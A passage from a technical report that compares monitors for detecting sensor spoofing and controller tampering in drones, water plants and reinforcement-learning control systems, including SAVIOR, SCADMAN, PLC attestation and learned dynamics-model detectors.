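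At the start of each monitoring window, the model copies the vehicle's current state. For the rest of the window, it predicts from only the targets and its own previous state, so false readings during that time can't affect its predictions. The monitor squares the difference between each reading and its prediction, averages the squares over the window so far, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. If the window ends without an alarm, the average resets to zero so that small modelling errors don't accumulate over a long flight.

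The window length and the error threshold both come from the test missions. The model tends to complete a manoeuvre slightly later than the real vehicle, so the window is as long as the greatest lag between the two. The threshold is the largest error accumulated within any window of that length. For the IRIS+ with ArduCopter, the window is 2.6 seconds and the threshold is 91. Since the monitor averages the squared error in degrees, this threshold corresponds to a steady error of about 9.5°.

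A simplified model with one state instead of three makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the predicted roll closes half of its remaining distance to the target at each step, so that

$$\hat\phi_{k+1} = 0.5\,\hat\phi_k + 0.5\,\phi^*_k .$$

The drone starts level and receives a target of 20°. In the spoofed run, false gyroscope data corrupt the roll reading from 0.3 seconds.

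| Time | Predicted roll | Normal reading | Average squared error | Spoofed reading | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10.0° | 8° | 4.0 | 8° | 4.0 |
| 0.2 s | 15.0° | 14° | 2.5 | 14° | 2.5 |
| 0.3 s | 17.5° | 17° | 1.8 | 30° | 53.8 |
| 0.4 s | 18.8° | 19° | 1.3 | 2° | 110.5 |

In the normal run, the average stays well below the threshold of 91. In the spoofed run, the first false reading differs from the prediction by 12.5°, but it doesn't raise an alarm because the two accurate readings before it keep the average below the threshold. The second false reading differs by almost 17° and raises the average above the threshold 0.1 seconds after the attack began.

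### How well the monitor did

Choi and colleagues tested eight quadrotors, two ground rovers and a hexarotor. They count these as eleven vehicles, but one quadrotor appears twice with different autopilots, so ten are distinct. Four were real and the others were simulated.

The team staged three types of attack. Sensor spoofing falsified inertial or GPS readings, control signal spoofing altered the signals on their way to the motors, and parameter corruption changed the controller's settings in memory. The team lacked equipment such as acoustic transmitters, so it inserted code to produce the effects of all three. The monitor detected every attack in 20 attacked missions per vehicle, after 0.2 seconds on average, and raised no alarms in 20 new normal missions per vehicle. It slowed the control program by 0.5% to 2.3%.

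Six further attacks on two of the real vehicles show how the delay depends on the type of attack:

| Vehicle | What the attack changed | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Inertial sensor reading | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | Signal to one motor, held constant | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | A control gain, by a factor of 6 | 1.1 s |
| Rover | Steering signal | 0.1 s |
| Rover | GPS position | 0.6 s |
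| Rover | Heading sensor, set to +30°, 0° and −30° in turn | Not reported |

The corrupted gain took longest to detect because the quadrotor lost its balance gradually. The first two attacks triggered alarms quickly but still crashed the quadrotor, because the prototype only issues a warning.

The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look. No false alarms in 220 missions is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 75 missions, which would be a nuisance for a drone that flies several times a day. The attacks were also mostly crude. In a test of attack strength, one of the milder settings replaced the roll reading with random values of up to 36° in either direction, nearly four times the steady error that triggers an alarm. When Choi and colleagues varied the threshold, the monitor missed attacks only at very high values. The attacks evidently caused errors far above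 the chosen threshold, so these tests provide little evidence about subtler attacks.

The monitor's tolerance of wind is more impressive. During a sharp turn, the error stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres per second (storm force) and rose markedly only at 30.

### One model for vehicle and controller

The identified model takes the target as input and outputs the angle the vehicle reaches, so it includes everything in between, including the control law. A control invariant is therefore a closed-loop relation. In a survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong reserve the term "physical invariant" for a property that follows from immutable physical laws, and Choi and colleagues' equations don't meet that definition.

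To demonstrate the difference, Choi and colleagues used the model identified for the IRIS+ with the PX4 autopilot to predict the behavior of the same type of quadrotor running ArduCopter. The predictions had substantial errors even though only the control program differed. A quadrotor's model also failed on a hexarotor that ran the same control program.

This dependence on the controller helps the monitor detect attacks. In the attack on the control gain, the sensor readings were accurate and the motors responded correctly to commands, so the laws of motion held. The monitor could detect the attack only because its model included the original gain. However, the monitor cannot distinguish such an attack from a legitimate change to the controller. An operator who retunes or replaces the autopilot presumably has to fly new test missions and identify the model again.

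### SAVIOR: physical equations and a cumulative sum

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, start from the motor commands instead of the target. Their quadrotor model consists of 12 differential equations for position, speed, angles and rates of rotation. The equation for roll is

$$\dot\omega_\phi = \frac{U_\phi}{I_x} + \dot\theta\,\dot\psi\,\frac{I_y - I_z}{I_x}, \qquad U_\phi = b\,l\,(\Omega_2^2 - \Omega_4^2),$$

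where $\omega_\phi$ is the roll rate, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the pitch and yaw angles (nose up or down, and heading), the $I$ terms are moments of inertia, $\Omega_2$ and $\Omega_4$ are the speeds of two opposite rotors, $l$ is the length of an arm and $b$ is a thrust factor. The control law does not appear anywhere. These are plant relations, and they hold whether a PID law, a human pilot or a neural network computes the motor commands.

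The equations are also nonlinear. The vertical acceleration, for example, is

$$\dot v_z = \frac{U_t}{m}\cos\phi\cos\theta - g ,$$

with total thrust $U_t$, mass $m$ and gravity $g$. If a hovering drone rolls by 30° without adding thrust, only 87% of its thrust still points upwards, and it accelerates downwards at about 1.3 m/s². A linear model fitted around level flight misses this effect.

SAVIOR uses system identification too, but only to find seven physical constants, such as mass and thrust factor. An extended Kalman filter then predicts the next readings. A Kalman filter combines a model's prediction with noisy measurements, weighting each by its reliability. The extended version approximates nonlinear equations with linear ones at every step.

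Finally, SAVIOR's alarm test replaces the fixed window with the cumulative sum that exposes a slow leak in the tank, $S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$, and keeps a separate sum for each sensor. Suppose roll residuals normally average 0.5°, the allowance $\delta$ is 1, and the alarm threshold is 10. The sum then stays near zero. If a fault raises the residual to a steady 3°, the sum grows by 2 at each step and passes the threshold at the sixth. In Choi and colleagues' monitor, a steady 3° error gives an average squared error of 9, a tenth of the IRIS+ threshold, so it raises no alarm.

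If the system's dynamics are known, engineers can calculate these settings instead of choosing them by trial and error. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives a way to tune a cumulative-sum test for a desired false alarm rate.

Quinonez and colleagues implemented SAVIOR on an Intel Aero drone and a small autonomous car. It took 0.2 seconds to detect a GPS attack on a drone and 0.1 seconds to detect false camera images that shifted the car's lane by half a metre. It used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% of the car's. The team also compared SAVIOR with their own version of Choi and colleagues' monitor by adding false offsets to the drone's gyroscope readings. SAVIOR caught nearly all the attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, whereas the older monitor had a false alarm rate of around 40% when it caught almost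 as many.

That 40% is hard to reconcile with the zero false alarms that Choi and colleagues reported. One reason is that catching weaker attacks requires a lower threshold. Another is that the reimplementation differed from the original by using a linear Kalman filter and a 3-second window. The comparison also changed the model and the alarm test together, so it can't show how much each contributed. SAVIOR's advantage is probably real, because a more accurate model permits a tighter threshold, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

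SAVIOR did worse in simulated wind, where a sudden gust caused false alarms. The controller changes the rotor speeds to counter the gust, and SAVIOR's equations, which assume still air, then predict a movement that doesn't happen. Choi and colleagues' model probably handles gusts better because it also includes the controller. As long as the controller keeps the drone at the target angle, the relation between the target and actual angles still holds. Quinonez and colleagues found that adding wind measurements to their equations could prevent the false alarms, but this requires another sensor.

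### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Dash, Karimibuiki and Pattabiraman (2020) showed that attacks can stay below the thresholds of control-based monitors and still crash a vehicle or take it far from its target. They demonstrated this on eight vehicle systems, three of them real.

Quinonez and colleagues accept that no monitor can rule out undetected attacks. If a model predicted a drone's motion perfectly, the drone would need no sensors, and any error in the model leaves an attacker some room to act undetected. So they judge a monitor by how much harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm. Murguia and Ruths had earlier calculated an upper limit on such harm for a class of sensor attacks, and used it to measure the advantage of a cumulative sum over a test that uses one measurement at a time.

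By this standard, SAVIOR did much better than the version of Choi and colleagues' monitor it was compared with. In one test with the older monitor, an undetected 20-second attack on the altitude reading crashed the drone. Under SAVIOR, the drone's altitude changed only slowly, and the drone returned to the right height once the attack ended. Whether a limited deviation is acceptable depends on the surroundings, since a drone over an empty field has more room for error than one beside a building.

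Later systems further limit what an attacker can do undetected. In *VIMU*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a filter that smooths out the gyroscope's rapid noise, so that a persistent deviation stands out and the threshold can be tighter. Their physical model also includes air drag and losses in the motors and battery. They report that their detector identifies more stealthy attacks than SAVIOR or Choi and colleagues' detector. They also assume a stronger attacker, who may know the vehicle's physical properties, the settings of its autopilot and detector, and its manoeuvre commands. Choi and colleagues assumed that the attacker lacks at least one of three similar pieces of knowledge. But VIMU predicts motion from the motor commands and assumes that the motors carry them out, so it does not cover the attacks on motor signals that Choi and colleagues' monitor detected.

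Another option is to add a sensor that the attack can't reach. *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) fits the drone with tachometers, which count the turns of each propeller. Meng and colleagues say that neither sound nor electromagnetic interference can compromise them. A physical model combines the rotor speeds with position and heading to estimate the drone's attitude without the inertial sensors. The monitor compares this estimate with the inertial readings, using a cumulative sum with a sliding window, and the drone can fly on the estimate after an alarm. Meng and colleagues tested this in simulation and on real drones, where it withstood attacks that defeated two earlier defences. The estimate is less accurate in fast manoeuvres because its formulas for thrust and torque assume the drone is nearly hovering.

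## Which invariants remain when the controller is learned?

When a neural network replaces a drone's autopilot, whether an invariant still holds depends on which part of the control loop it comes from. SAVIOR's equations of motion would still hold, but the model that Choi and colleagues identified would not.

### Three kinds of relation

A plant relation depends only on the plant's dynamics $f$, so it holds for any sequence of commands. A controller relation depends only on the policy $\pi$, so it would hold even if the controller received invented readings. A closed-loop relation depends on both, so a change to either can break it.

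| Kind | In the tank | In a quadrotor | Under a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant relation | The level changes by inflow minus outflow | The roll rate changes with the difference in thrust between opposite rotors | Holds |
| Controller relation | Below 25 cm the pump is off | Motor commands follow a PID formula | Fails, unless training reproduced it or engineers imposed it |
| Closed-loop relation | The level returns to its target within a known time | The roll angle follows its target | Changes, and may need a different type of model |

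This way of sorting invariants is specific to this report. Feng and colleagues, for example, define an invariant rule as a physical condition that every state of the plant must satisfy, but many of their rules come from control logic.

Mining a log doesn't show whether a rule comes from the plant or the controller. The plant relation "if water flows through the outlet, the pump is on" and the controller rule "below 25 cm the pump is off" can both have a confidence of 1 in the same log. Operators could tell them apart by running the plant for a while on unusual but safe commands. Rules that break depend on the controller, and rules that still hold are probably plant relations.

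Even a relation that comes from the plant may need to be re-estimated when the controller changes. Suppose a detector learned the pump's usual flow while the old rules kept the tank level between 25 and 80 cm. A policy that keeps the tank nearly full raises the pressure at the pump's inlet, which may increase the flow. If it does, the pump still causes the flow, but the detector's estimate of the usual flow is too low.

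### One evening in the tank

*Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2021) reproduces part of the program that runs SWaT's first stage. In that program, a low-level alarm opens the inlet valve and a high-level alarm shuts it. Suppose the controller for the example tank opens the valve at 40 cm and shuts it at 80 cm. Then "below 40 cm the valve is open" is a controller relation.

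The learned policy also receives the water level, along with the electricity price and a demand forecast. Letting water in costs money because an upstream pump has to lift it. On this evening, the price falls at 18:00, the forecast shows light demand, and the outlet pump runs throughout.

| Time | Price | Level under the rules | Valve | Level under the policy | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:52 | High | 39 cm | Open | 39 cm | Shut |
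| 17:56 | High | 41 cm | Open | 33 cm | Shut |
| 18:00 | Low | 43 cm | Open | 27 cm | Open |
| 18:04 | Low | 45 cm | Open | 29 cm | Open |

The water level follows the tank's mass balance under both controllers, rising by 2 cm in four minutes with the valve open and falling by 6 cm with it shut. The controller relation, however, fails under the policy from 17:52 to 18:00, which produces 480 false alarms at one data point per second.

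On another evening, with heavy demand in the forecast, the same policy might open the valve at 60 cm, so no fixed level determines whether the valve is open or shut.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

Mining new rules from a log of the policy's operation would only partly help. If the valve is open only three quarters of the time when the level is below 40 cm, the miner discards the old rule. A longer rule, such as "below 40 cm and at the low price, the valve is open", might still hold every time, but the miner can find it only if the log records the price.

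Feng and colleagues' methods for turning sensor readings into predicates also become less reliable. For the tank, their assumption of a few hidden control states depends more on the actuators than on whether the controller is learned. If the valve and pump can only be on or off, changes in the level fall into the same four clusters under any controller. If the policy can open the valve partway, the level can change at any rate from −1.5 to 2 cm a minute, and the clusters disappear. A PID law acting on the same valve would have the same effect.

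Learning more seriously undermines the assumption that actuators switch at repeatable readings. The example policy opens the valve at 27 cm one evening and 60 cm another. If the log includes the price and the forecast, the miner might recover some of this pattern. But a network's switching boundary is usually curved, and the miner's linear formulas can match it only over a short stretch.

Linear identified models run into a related problem. If the plant is linear, with $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$ and $y_k = C x_k$, and the controller applies a fixed gain, $u_k = K y_k$, then

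$$x_{k+1} = (A + BKC)\,x_k .$$

A single matrix can describe a linear control loop, but generally not one that contains a neural network, because the network's gain varies with its inputs. Suppose a policy opens the tank's valve by 1% for each centimetre of shortfall up to 10 cm, then more and more steeply, until the valve is 80% open at a shortfall of 20 cm. With the pump off, a linear model fitted to small shortfalls predicts that a 20 cm shortfall will shrink by 0.4 cm in the next minute. It actually shrinks by 1.6 cm, so the residual is 1.2 cm even though there is no fault.

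Near a single operating point, the error may be small enough to ignore. A policy that keeps a drone close to hovering may behave almost linearly, in which case new test missions would yield a usable model. The larger problem is that Choi and colleagues' model takes a target angle as its input. A policy trained to limit spillage and electricity costs has no target level, so this tank has no relation between target and response.

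### A copy of the policy as an exact check

A frozen, deterministic policy also provides an invariant, because every command satisfies $u_k = \pi(y_k)$ exactly, however complicated $\pi$ is. A monitor can check this by recomputing the commands with a trusted copy of the policy, without extracting readable rules from the network.

Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor of this type, called SCADMAN, for conventional controllers. It merges the programs of all the plant's PLCs into one and runs the result alongside the plant. In each control cycle, it

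1. predicts the sensor readings from the previous cycle's readings and commands, using physical models such as the tank's mass balance;
2. compares the reported readings with the predictions;
3. runs the merged program on the readings that pass, which gives the commands the PLCs should issue;
4. compares these with the commands they did issue.

A small sensor error can make the third step go wrong near a switching level. If a pump switches at a reading of 800 and the true value lies between 799.3 and 800.5, the program might follow either branch. SCADMAN then runs both branches and accepts either command. This allowance reduced its false positive rate on SWaT's normal data from 0.36% to zero at the usual tolerance of 5 mm for tank levels. The false alarms had occurred because some actuators switched one cycle earlier or later than SCADMAN had computed.

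Adepu and colleagues report that SCADMAN detected all 36 attacks in the SWaT recording, more than any of the mined rule sets. It is not obvious how it detected one of them, a falsified differential pressure reading that *SRLR* describes. The physical models that Adepu and colleagues describe cover tank levels, flows, and the states of pumps and valves, and the merged program would compute the same commands from the false reading as the PLC did.

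A copy of a learned policy could take the place of the merged program, and the mass balance would stay as it is. Each check would then cover some of the other's blind spots:

| What happens | Recomputed command | Mass balance, using the logged command |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the network | Differs as soon as the two networks disagree | Holds |
| Someone alters a command before the monitor logs it | Differs | Holds |
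| Someone alters a command after logging, or the valve jams | Agrees | Breaks |
| Someone spoofs the level sensor | Agrees | Breaks, unless the false reading drifts slowly |
| Training left a flaw in the policy | Agrees | Holds |

Recomputing the controller's output does not detect spoofing, because the copy receives the same false reading as the controller. If the sensor reports 70 cm while the tank is nearly empty, both networks may keep the valve shut, and only a check based on the tank's physics can detect the problem.

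Neither check detects a flaw in the policy itself. For example, electricity prices occasionally turn negative, and a policy that never saw a negative price in training might respond to one by keeping the valve shut at 10 cm. The copy computes the same command, the level falls exactly as the mass balance predicts, and the tank runs dry without an alarm. Preventing this requires a limit on the level itself, which could be enforced by a shield, a component that overrides unsafe commands.

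### Checking a controller with a neural stand-in

Attestation is a check that a device is running its original program. It usually requires special hardware or access to the device's firmware, which many PLCs don't offer. Chen and colleagues therefore attest a PLC's behaviour. They train a neural network to predict the PLC's commands from its inputs, run it on a separate device that receives the same inputs, and raise an alarm when the predicted and actual commands differ.

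They first translated SWaT's six PLC programs into Python. The programs have 1,747 input variables, so they used an automatic search that changed inputs at random to find the ones that could affect a command. They then ran the programs on random combinations of these inputs and trained a network on the resulting commands. The programs ran offline, without any water moving, so the network learned only controller relations.

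The network was close to 100% accurate in the offline tests, but on four hours of data from the real plant its false alarm rate for the second PLC was 24%. The false alarms came from one combination of inputs that the plant often produced and the network got wrong. After the team added 100 correct copies of that combination to the training data, the rate fell to 0.01%. A stand-in for a learned policy could be much harder to correct this way, because SWaT's programs respond mainly to alarms and on-off states, while a policy may take in many continuous readings.

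To test detection, Chen and colleagues made 120 altered versions of the programs and ran each on 1,000 inputs for which its commands differed from the original's. The network detected the alteration every time. This result follows almost directly from the network's accuracy, since if it always predicts the right command, a wrong command will always differ from the prediction. The test doesn't measure how long an altered program might run before it receives an input that changes its commands. An intruder could write code that behaves normally until a particular date, and the monitor would have nothing to detect before then.

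Chen and colleagues also considered an intruder who adds small errors to the sensor readings to mislead the monitor's network. Errors of up to 1% changed some predicted command in 9% of attempts, but produced the particular command the intruder needed in only 0.2%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that an intruder can't realistically alter a PLC and also fool the monitor into predicting the altered commands. When the controller is itself a network and the monitor is an exact copy of it, the intruder has the easier option of changing only the sensor readings. Errors crafted to change the policy's command will change the copy's command in the same way, so the two still agree.

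An operator who has the policy's weights doesn't need a stand-in, because an exact copy is simpler and more accurate. A stand-in might be useful when a vendor keeps the weights secret, because the vendor could train one offline and give the operator only the stand-in, much as Chen and colleagues' network protects the PLC's source code.

### Randomness, memory and continued learning

Chen et al. and Adepu et al. tested only deterministic PLC programs. The effects of a learned policy's other properties on recomputation follow from the definitions but still need testing on a real plant.

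Some policies choose their commands partly at random, which helps them explore during training and sometimes continues in use. The check remains exact if the copy receives the same random numbers; otherwise, it becomes statistical. Suppose the policy's valve openings scatter around a computed mean with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an intruder adds 2 points to every command. No single command looks suspicious, but the average of $n$ deviations has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift reaches three standard errors after about 56 commands. The check cannot detect an intruder who needs just one bad command and can choose one within the normal scatter.

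Even a check on a deterministic policy may need some tolerance. Two processors can round the same calculation differently, and a tiny difference can flip an on-off command near the switching boundary. The check may also need to allow for delays. In their validation on SWaT, Chen and colleagues checked each pump's state one second after the command but allowed valves 7 to 10 seconds.

A policy with memory computes its command from an internal state $h_k$ as well as the current reading:

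$$u_k = \pi(h_k, y_k), \qquad h_{k+1} = g(h_k, y_k).$$

The relation is still exact, but it now involves the whole history of readings. The copy has to start in the same state as the controller and receive every reading, and one lost message can make their states diverge. The monitor could read the controller's internal state directly, but then it would rely on the device it is supposed to check. Hand-written programs also have memory. SWaT's inlet valve keeps its position while the water level is between the two alarms, so Chen and colleagues give their network the actuators' current states and some of the PLC's internal variables.

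Continued learning disrupts the relation between readings and commands the most, because the policy $\pi$ itself changes. If engineers update the policy once a month, they can approve each version and install the same one in the monitor, which restores an exact relation until the next update. If the policy adjusts its parameters after every few readings, the monitor's copy has to repeat each adjustment with the same data in the same order. The copy would then also learn from any false data an intruder supplied, so its recomputed commands would match the corrupted policy's commands.

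### How far traces reveal a controller's logic

Older plants often run controllers whose fixed rules their operators cannot read because the source code is lost or confidential. Two recent methods are designed to recover such rules from recorded inputs and outputs, and they give some idea of how well the same approach would work on a learned policy.

*SRLR* describes a search for a formula that reproduces the commands. A recurrent network proposes formulas symbol by symbol and learns from a score based on their prediction error. Many control laws contain integrals and derivatives, which make them awkward to search for directly, so the method can instead search for a transfer function, a ratio of polynomials in a variable $s$, where differentiation becomes multiplication by $s$. If a controller switches between several laws, the method finds a formula that fits some of the data, sets those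 points aside and repeats the search on the rest. It also penalises long formulas.

A test on a smoothing filter demonstrates why the penalty is needed. The true formula was

$$y_t = 0.8\,x_t + 0.16\,x_{t-1} + 0.032\,x_{t-2} .$$

Without the penalty, the search returned a nested fraction that did not resemble this formula but still scored 0.9966 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. A close fit to the log is therefore weak evidence that a formula is the controller's real one. With the penalty and a procedure for discarding outliers, the method recovered coefficients of 0.7985, 0.1628 and 0.0305 even from contaminated data.

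The method also did well on a simulated power grid whose controller switches between two control laws when the error passes 0.1. It estimated the threshold as 0.0979. For one of the laws, the true transfer function was $(3.3s + 2.1)/(s + 1)$, and the recovered one was equivalent to $(3.28s + 2.20)/(s + 1.04)$.

On SWaT, the method's 15 rules achieved a TPR of 72%. The reported FPR is 0.68%, but the reported precision implies about 0.2%, so the rules would cause roughly three to ten minutes of false alarms a day. Both rates may be optimistic, because the evaluation used the alarm threshold that gave the best results on the test data. One rule predicts the state of a pump from a sum that includes the cube of a chemical reading multiplied by a flow rate. Anyone programming a PLC is unlikely to have written that formula, so it probably captures a correlation in the log that happens to coincide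 with the program's behaviour.

*SRLR* assumes that sensor readings are accurate, and it excludes controllers whose logic has no compact formula. These include model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future at every step, and programs with dozens of branches. A policy that trades the current price against forecast demand resembles model predictive control more than a PID law, so the method would probably fail on it.

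*Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) uses a large language model to write a complete PLC program from recorded inputs and outputs. The model receives a summary of the recording and proposes a program. Software then runs the program on the recorded inputs and returns examples of any mismatches. The model can use up to three such checks. The method reproduced the recorded outputs exactly for 43 of 47 programs from public collections. On new inputs of the same type, the recovered programs agreed with the originals in 94% of control cycles on average.

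The recovered programs' average agreement fell to 83% on inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, and one pulse generator fell from 100% to 13%. Most of the errors were in branches that the recording had never exercised, such as a counter that never reached its limit. When Chang and Khan added one recording aimed at such branches for 31 of the programs, agreement on further rare inputs rose from 80% to 98%. Engineers can do this for a PLC because they can list the unusual situations worth trying. A neural network has no such branches to list, and a policy with twenty continuous inputs has far too many combinations to test individually.

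The language model also benefited from familiar building blocks such as timers. Chang and Khan compared it with a classical algorithm that builds a state machine from the data without using timers. The algorithm needed 30 states to represent a three-second delay, one for each control cycle. It matched 97% of the recorded cycles but only 40% of new ones. The language model could write the same delay as a single timer because it could draw on the conventions of human-written PLC programs. A controller that is a trained network has no timers or counters to recognise, so this advantage would presumably disappear.

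The method may also raise false alarms when the monitor lacks a signal that the controller uses. Chang and Khan applied it to a water treatment process in HAI, a testbed that connects real industrial controllers to a partly simulated plant. The recovered program explained more than 99% of the variance in the pump and valve commands on unseen data. It caught the single attack on that process with 12 false alarms in 64 hours, while a fixed normal range for the pump command caused 489. All 12 false alarms occurred when the load was within 1 MW of a switching point, which suggests that the controller uses a filtered or unrecorded signal there. A monitor for the example tank would have the same problem on a larger scale if it received the level but not the price or the forecast.

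### Is it true that no fixed invariants remain?

The claim that learned control policies have no fixed physical invariants is false for a well-metered plant under a frozen, deterministic policy. The mass balance still holds, and the policy supplies an exact relation between its inputs and actions that is stricter than any mined rule. But the operator loses a readable standard of good behaviour, because a copy of the network describes only what the controller does, while the old threshold rules also described roughly what its engineers thought it should do.

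The claim is partly true when relations exist but the monitor can't compute them. The monitor may lack the policy's weights, random numbers, internal state or some of its inputs. The plant may also lack the necessary meters, as WADI does. Some checks then become statistical and others impossible, but a running pump should still produce a flow.

The claim that learned control policies have no fixed physical invariants is closest to true when a policy keeps learning on a plant whose physics the available sensors barely capture. A robot arm that picks up unfamiliar objects obeys Newton's laws, but a camera image doesn't reveal an object's mass or how slippery it is, so nobody can write down the equation that the next image should satisfy. If the policy also changes after every shift, a copy saved the day before no longer predicts its commands.

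## Can a learned model of the dynamics replace the invariants?

When nobody can write down a plant's equations, a neural network can often learn to approximate them from recordings. Engineers train a dynamics model to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, then run it alongside the policy and raise an alarm when the prediction error is too large. SAVIOR applies the same residual test to drones, but with the textbook equations of motion instead of a learned function.

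### Why the model needs the action

Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ is

$$p(x' \mid x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\; p(x' \mid x, u) .$$

The first factor in the sum describes the controller and the second describes the plant. A model that predicts $x'$ from $x$ alone, like the output-only models Urbina and colleagues tested, learns the combined behavior of both, while a model that also receives the action $u$ has to learn only the plant.

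When the tank is at 39 cm and the outlet pump is running, the old threshold rules open the inlet valve, and the level rises by 0.5 cm in the next minute. The learned policy keeps the valve shut until electricity is cheap, so the level falls by 1.5 cm. A model trained under the old rules without the valve command as an input is wrong by 2 cm, although nothing has broken. A model that receives the command predicts the fall, and it would still help detect a jammed valve.

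A learned model of the dynamics can replace plant relations, even ones that nobody could have derived by hand, but not controller relations such as "below 25 cm the pump is off". This is because the model predicts the effects of any command, whether or not the command is sensible.

Including the action has a small measured benefit. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and a simplified video game. Adding the action to their own detector raised the AUC (here, the chance that an anomalous time step scores higher than a normal one) by only 0.010 and triggered the alarm about six steps earlier. They suggest the gain was small because their policies were nearly deterministic, so the state already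 implied the action. They also fitted every detector to the same frozen policy that it later monitored, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when someone replaces the policy, which is when the action should matter most.

Giving the model the action as an input helps only if the training data cover that action in similar states. Suppose the old rules always shut the valve at 80 cm. The log then contains no example of an open valve at 85 cm, so the model's prediction for that case is an extrapolation. A new policy that fills the tank higher could cause false alarms there, or a fault could go unnoticed because the prediction happens to match it. Recordings from reinforcement learning probably cover more of these cases than recordings of a finished controller, because a policy tries many bad actions early in training.

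### Scaling the error by its expected size

The plain residual, $|x_{k+1} - \hat{x}_{k+1}|$, treats all errors of the same size alike, even though some situations are harder to predict than others. A probabilistic model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reading, both of which depend on the state and action. The scaled score is

$$s_{k+1} = \frac{|x_{k+1} - \mu|}{\sigma} .$$

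Suppose the water in the tank is calm while the valve is shut, but an open valve makes waves that disturb the level sensor.

| Situation | Predicted level | $\sigma$ | Measured level | Plain error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water, new leak | 50.0 cm | 0.2 cm | 49.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 5.0 |
| Waves, no fault | 52.0 cm | 1.5 cm | 54.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 1.3 |

A threshold of 3 on the scaled error flags the leak but not the waves. No threshold on the plain error can do this, because the harmless waves cause an error twice as large as the leak does. Many detectors use a related score, the negative log-likelihood, which for a normal distribution is $\tfrac12 s^2 + \log\sigma$ plus a constant. It is 10.9 for the leak and 1.3 for the waves.

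All this depends on $\sigma$ being right, and a single network may predict a small $\sigma$ in a situation unlike anything in its training data. An ensemble helps to expose this. Engineers train $M$ networks from different starting weights, often on different samples of the data, and combine their predictions:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

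The first term estimates the plant's own randomness. The second measures disagreement among the networks, which tends to grow where training data were scarce. Dividing the residual by the total makes the monitor least sensitive where the model is least reliable, so it is probably better to report strong disagreement as a separate warning. Disagreement can't replace the residual, because it is calculated without using what happened next. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, disagreement had an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.911 for a single network's prediction error.

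PEDM, a detector introduced by Haider and colleagues in 2023, became the usual baseline for later work. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, each network in an ensemble samples candidate next states, and the anomaly score is the smallest error among the candidates. This works well when several outcomes are possible. If a ball may bounce left or right, a model that predicts the average is wrong either way, but one of PEDM's samples is probably close.

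Mittag and colleagues' own detector is based on an idea from physics. It compares how likely a transition is forwards in time with how likely it is in reverse. Dropping the reverse model made no statistically significant difference to the AUC and raised alarms two steps sooner, so they recommend using only the forward model. This version calculates each transition's negative log-likelihood, compares it with the normal value at the same time step of the task, and averages the last 20 results. Its AUC was about 0.96, compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

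Most of that advantage seems to come from the averaging. On medium-strength anomalies, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the full version's AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The comparison provides less evidence about scaling, because Mittag and colleagues used one fixed error covariance for each task instead of a $\sigma$ that varies with the situation.

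A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. At the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, the full version's FPR was 12.8% and PEDM's was 22%. Even the lower rate means a false alarm on about one in eight normal steps, which an operator could hardly work with. Three of the four anomaly types behind these figures were corruptions added to the recording afterwards, so the policy never acted on the false readings, as it would have in a real spoofing attack.

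*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to dynamics models. A pendulum swinging faster than it did in training still obeys the same physics, so a good dynamics model may predict it well even though the policy has hardly any experience of such speeds. The paper's detector uses five autoencoders, networks that compress the new state and reconstruct it with the previous state as context. Reconstruction tends to be poor for transitions that were rare in training, and conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold. With altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUC was 0.73 to 0.81 on four simulated tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. But the autoencoders don't receive the action, so a new policy could make a healthy plant look abnormal.

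PEDM's AUC on the lunar lander was 0.65 in Prashant and colleagues' study and 0.885 in Mittag and colleagues' main comparison. Prashant and colleagues changed the gravity and wind, while Mittag and colleagues mostly corrupted sensor readings, so an AUC means little without a description of the anomalies. A learned model may not always be worth the extra computation. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simple statistics of a run match or beat contemporary detectors with about 600 times less computation.

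### World models on robots

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms already train a dynamics model (a world model) so that the policy can practise on predicted experience. Engineers usually discard this model after training. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) instead keeps the model to monitor policies trained with the DreamerV3 algorithm.

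An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a recurrent network summarises the past. Together these form a latent state. The policy chooses an action from the latent state, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps. A decoder converts each predicted latent state back into sensor readings. Once the 16 steps have passed in reality, the monitor computes

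$$e_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} |\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|$$

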